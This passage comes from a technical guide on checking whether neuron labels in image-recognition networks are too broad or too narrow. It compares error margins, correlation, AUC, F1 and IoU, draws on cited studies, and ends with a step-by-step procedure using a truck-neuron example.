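To tell whether a label is too narrow, the user has to check what else activates the neuron. Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024) did this in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* for the scene-recognition network they had labelled with concept induction. They again used images from Google, but measured the response to images without the label at several thresholds, each a percentage of the neuron's highest activation.

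| Label | Neurons | Own images, any activation | Other images, any activation | Other images, above 20% | Other images, above 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central reservation | 43 | 95.5% | 85.0% | 58.0% | 19.7% |
| Buffet | 62 | 83.6% | 32.7% | 12.4% | 3.7% |
| Skyscraper | 22 | 99.4% | 54.9% | 21.9% | 1.0% |
| Skyscraper | 22, 54 and 63 together | 95.4% | 29.1% | 3.0% | 0.2% |

Testing neuron 43 only on images of central reservations would have supported the label "central reservation", even though 85% of other images also activated the neuron. Raising the activation threshold removes many of these false detections, but it must also exclude some images that match the label. The published results give the activation rate for matching images only at the lowest threshold, so they don't show how many of those images higher thresholds would miss. Requiring several neurons to be active at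 once also reduces false detections, but this tests a label for the group rather than for one neuron.

The user should then look at which other images activate the neuron. If they mostly show roads without a central reservation, "road" might be a better label, but a broader word won't help if they show unrelated things.

The error margin is the share of images without the labeled concept that still activate the neuron, but Dalal and colleagues interpret it as the chance that a detection is wrong. For the buffet neuron, they write that activation above 20% of the maximum signals a buffet and is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases. The chance of a wrong detection also depends on how common buffets are. Suppose 10 of 1,000 images show a buffet and all 10 activate the neuron. At a 12.4% error margin, about 123 of the other 990 would activate it too, so 92% of the detections would be wrong.

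The truck example has the same problem. The label covers 18 of the neuron's 100 activating images (0.18). The other 82 are only 8.4% of all images without a garbage truck, so that percentage shows the error much less clearly.

Error margins can also change with the dataset. Dalal and colleagues repeated the measurements on photographs from ADE20K, after raters had added missing annotations to 1,050 of them. The rate outside the label was significantly lower than on the Google images for 13 to 23 of 33 labels, depending on the threshold. But above the 20% threshold, the rate rose from 12.4% to 25.8% for "buffet" and from 6.8% to 16.4% for "crosswalk".

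As with INVERT's p-values, statistical significance doesn't show whether a label is at the right level. In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024), which reports the experiments behind this analysis, all images of "outdoor scenery" activated neuron 18, but so did 76.1% of other images. The neuron responded significantly more strongly to outdoor scenery (p < 0.0001), but the label leaves out much of what activates it.

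### Correlation over the whole dataset

The correlation between a neuron's activations and the presence of the labelled concept accounts for both errors. Presence can be a yes or no from the dataset's annotations, or a probability estimated by a model such as SigLIP. The correlation is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

If both are simply on or off, the formula is:

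correlation = (share of images with both − share activating × share with the label) ÷ (product of the two standard deviations)

The correlation for "truck" is (0.09 − 0.10 × 0.10)/(0.30 × 0.30), or 0.89. "Garbage truck" has a correlation of 0.38 because 82 of the images that activate the neuron don't show garbage trucks. "Vehicle" has a correlation of 0.47 because 205 vehicle images don't activate the neuron. Unlike CoSy's AUC, correlation ranks "truck" highest of the three labels.

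Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested systematically which metrics respond to both errors. They started with the correct label for a neuron and a list of the images to which it applies, then changed the list in two ways:

- In the missing-labels test, they randomly removed about half the images from the list, which imitates a label that is too narrow.
- In the extra-labels test, they added random images until the list was about twice as long, which imitates a label that is too broad.

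A good metric should give the altered list a lower score. The team rescaled each metric to run from 0 to 1, then counted how often the score fell by more than 0.001. They used eight sets of neurons and similar units from vision and language models, and simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. To pass, a metric had to detect the change more than 90% of the time on both the real and the simulated neurons.

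Five of the 18 metrics passed. The table gives the results for real neurons. AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve) combines the share of the label's images that activate the neuron with the share of activating images that the label covers. F1 combines the same two shares at a single threshold.

| Metric | Detected missing labels | Detected extra labels | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
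| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Yes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | Yes |
| F1 score | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |
| AUC, as CoSy and INVERT use it | 52.8% | 100.0% | No |
| MAD | 59.8% | 99.3% | No |
| Share of the label's images that activate the neuron | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| Share of activating images that the label covers | 98.7% | 0.0% | No |

Most failures occur because concepts are rare, which is also why AUC hardly separated "garbage truck" from "truck" in the first section. If a neuron responded only to the 50 validation images of one ImageNet class, removing half of them from the concept's list of images would lower AUC from 1 to 0.99975, but IoU from 1 to 0.5.

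The team repeated the tests with real WordNet categories in a vision transformer, because randomly changing a list differs from moving up or down a taxonomy. They replaced each broad category with its largest subcategory, much like replacing "truck" with one kind of truck. Correlation fell for all 400 units tested and IoU for 91.6%, but CoSy's version of AUC fell for only 54.5%. When they replaced single classes with the next broader category, each of the three metrics fell for at least 96% of units.

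Oikarinen and colleagues stress that passing these tests is necessary but not sufficient for a metric to be reliable. Cosine similarity, for example, passes but depends on a neuron's average activation, so adding the same constant to every activation can make it favour very general labels. They recommend correlation instead, which subtracts the average first.

They also tested how consistently each metric scored correct labels above incorrect ones for output neurons of the same transformer. In the table below, a perfect score is 1. The second and third columns add broader categories, both as labels and as units to label.

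| Metric | ImageNet classes only | With broader categories | With broader categories, presence estimated by SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| AUPRC | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| IoU or F1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| AUC, as in CoSy | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| MAD | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

MAD was nearly perfect when all the labels were single classes but failed when they were at different levels. For users without annotated images, the last column shows the effect of replacing the dataset's labels with SigLIP's estimates, which lowered every score in the table, including correlation's. Correlation still scored 0.97 with the estimates when all the labels were single classes, so much of the difficulty seems to come from mixing levels. A user choosing between "truck" and "vehicle" should therefore check some of SigLIP's estimates by hand.

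Generated pictures can still contribute to a balanced test. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest using them to measure how often the label's images activate the neuron, then using real photographs to measure how many activating images the label covers. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × (first share × second share) ÷ (first share + second share)

"Garbage truck" gets 0.90 for the first share but only 0.18 for the second, so its F1 score is 0.30. "Truck" gets 0.90 for both, so its F1 score is also 0.90.

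### Asking people about more than the top images

Raters who see only the top-activating images can't tell whether a label is too broad. In their crowdsourced study, Oikarinen and colleagues instead used people's answers to estimate the correlation over the entire ImageNet validation set.

Asking three people about all 50,000 images would cost about $600 per label. A small random sample wouldn't work, because 90 random images would contain an average of only 0.09 examples of any one ImageNet class. The team therefore chose images in three steps:

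1. SigLIP estimates how likely the label is to apply to each image.
2. The software picks images at random, but favours those that contribute most to the estimated correlation, such as images with a high activation where the label probably applies.
3. When calculating the result, it gives less weight to the kinds of image it picked more often, so that the sample represents the whole dataset.

This procedure, called importance sampling, needed about 30 times fewer ratings than random sampling for the same accuracy.

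The raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk also made mistakes, about 13% of the time in a pilot. The team used Bayes' rule to combine their answers with a prior estimate of whether the label applied. Two yes answers raise a prior of 1% to only 31%, but they raise a SigLIP prior of 50% to 98%. Using SigLIP's estimates as priors reduced the number of ratings needed by about another factor of five.

The main study tested 1,000 labels, one from each of five methods for 100 neurons in each of two networks. Two people rated each of 90 images per label, and the study cost $720 in total. The table shows the average correlations, first with the same 1% prior for every image and then with SigLIP's priors.

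| Method | ResNet-50, 1% prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT-B/16, 1% prior | ViT-B/16, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations, one concept | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| INVERT, one concept | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| MAIA | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

Linear Explanations led in every column. It uses SigLIP to find its labels, so SigLIP's priors may give it an advantage. Its lead is smaller with the 1% prior, and standard errors of 0.01 to 0.02 make its lead over the second-best method on each network uncertain.

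Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that the methods based on large language models did no better than simpler ones partly because they rely on top-activating images, which leads to overly specific labels that miss weaker activations. The low correlations are consistent with this explanation, but the study didn't compare narrower and broader labels for the same neuron, so its results can't distinguish excessive specificity from other errors. The team also found that the language-model methods were less consistent and gave some neurons poor labels.

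The same approach could compare labels at different levels, but detecting small differences would take more ratings. In the pilot, the estimated correlation was off by about 12% on average with SigLIP's priors and 16% with the 1% prior, so a difference between 0.20 and 0.22 could easily be noise. The raters also weren't specialists, and the team warns that they may favour simple labels over ones that require expert knowledge.

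### Removing or replacing the object

Zaigrajew and colleagues tested LINE's labels by editing the named object out of photographs. This helps to show whether a neuron responds to the object or to its background. If a neuron labelled "spider" stays active after an editor removes the spider but leaves the web, the label is probably wrong. The test can't show how specific the label should be.

To check whether a label is too narrow or too broad, the user can replace the object in a photograph with one from a neighbouring category. If the activation stays high when a pickup replaces a garbage truck, "garbage truck" is too narrow. If the activation falls when a bus replaces the garbage truck, "vehicle" is probably too broad. The user should repeat each replacement in several photographs.

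This works best for objects with clear boundaries. *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts* studied a related use of edited images, as extra evidence for writing labels, on synthetic faces, tissue samples and satellite images. The edited images improved labels for localised concepts that an editor could add to an image, but had limited benefit for global concepts, where it is less clear what the edited image should look like. For example, it is easy to replace a truck but not an urban area in a satellite image.

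### A procedure for checking the level

To check a label, the user can compare it with one broader and one narrower alternative:

1. **Set some images aside.** Use one part of the dataset to find the label and another to test it, because a label chosen for its fit to certain images will tend to score too well on them. Make sure that the test images include enough examples of the narrowest label.
2. **Choose the alternatives.** For "truck", these could be "vehicle" and "garbage truck". Check that every example of the narrower label is also an example of the chosen one, and that every example of the chosen label belongs to the broader one.
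3. **Mark where each label applies.** Use the dataset's annotations if possible, and count every garbage truck as a truck and a vehicle. Otherwise, use a vision-language model and have people check a sample that includes strong, moderate and weak activations.
4. **Score all three on the same images.** Correlation is a good default because it doesn't require a threshold for activation. IoU or F1 is suitable if the user has a reason to choose a particular threshold.
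5. **Look at both kinds of error.** Calculate what share of the label's images activate the neuron and what share of the activating images the label covers. A low first share suggests that the label is too broad, and a low second share that it is too narrow. If both are low, the label may name the wrong thing.
6. **Report the loss of fit.** Give the chosen label's score, the best of the three scores and the difference between them. Repeating the calculation on random resamples of the test images shows how uncertain the difference is.

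For the truck neuron, "truck" has the highest correlation and therefore no loss. Choosing "vehicle" instead would lower the correlation by 0.42, and "garbage truck" would lower it by 0.51. A report could list the label as "Truck (correlation 0.89; vehicle 0.47; garbage truck 0.38)" so that readers could see how well it fits and how much worse the broader and narrower labels fit.

The user should also look at the images that don't match the label. If an alternative scores almost as well as the chosen label, the user can test one more step up or down. If all three scores are low, changing the level probably won't help, and the user should look for a different concept or give the neuron several labels.

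These scores don't show which level is most useful. "Vehicle" has a higher correlation than "garbage truck", but someone who wants to predict the neuron's response from its label may prefer "garbage truck". Correlation combines the two errors in a fixed way, which may not match how much each matters for the task.

People's judgements of wording don't establish how specific a label should be either, since ratings of "bird" were mixed in La Rosa and Gilpin's study. Users therefore have to decide what the label is for and how much fit they will give up, preferably before seeing the scores. An auditor grouping neurons might accept a correlation 0.05 below the best to get a broader word, while someone looking for a faulty cue might accept no loss.
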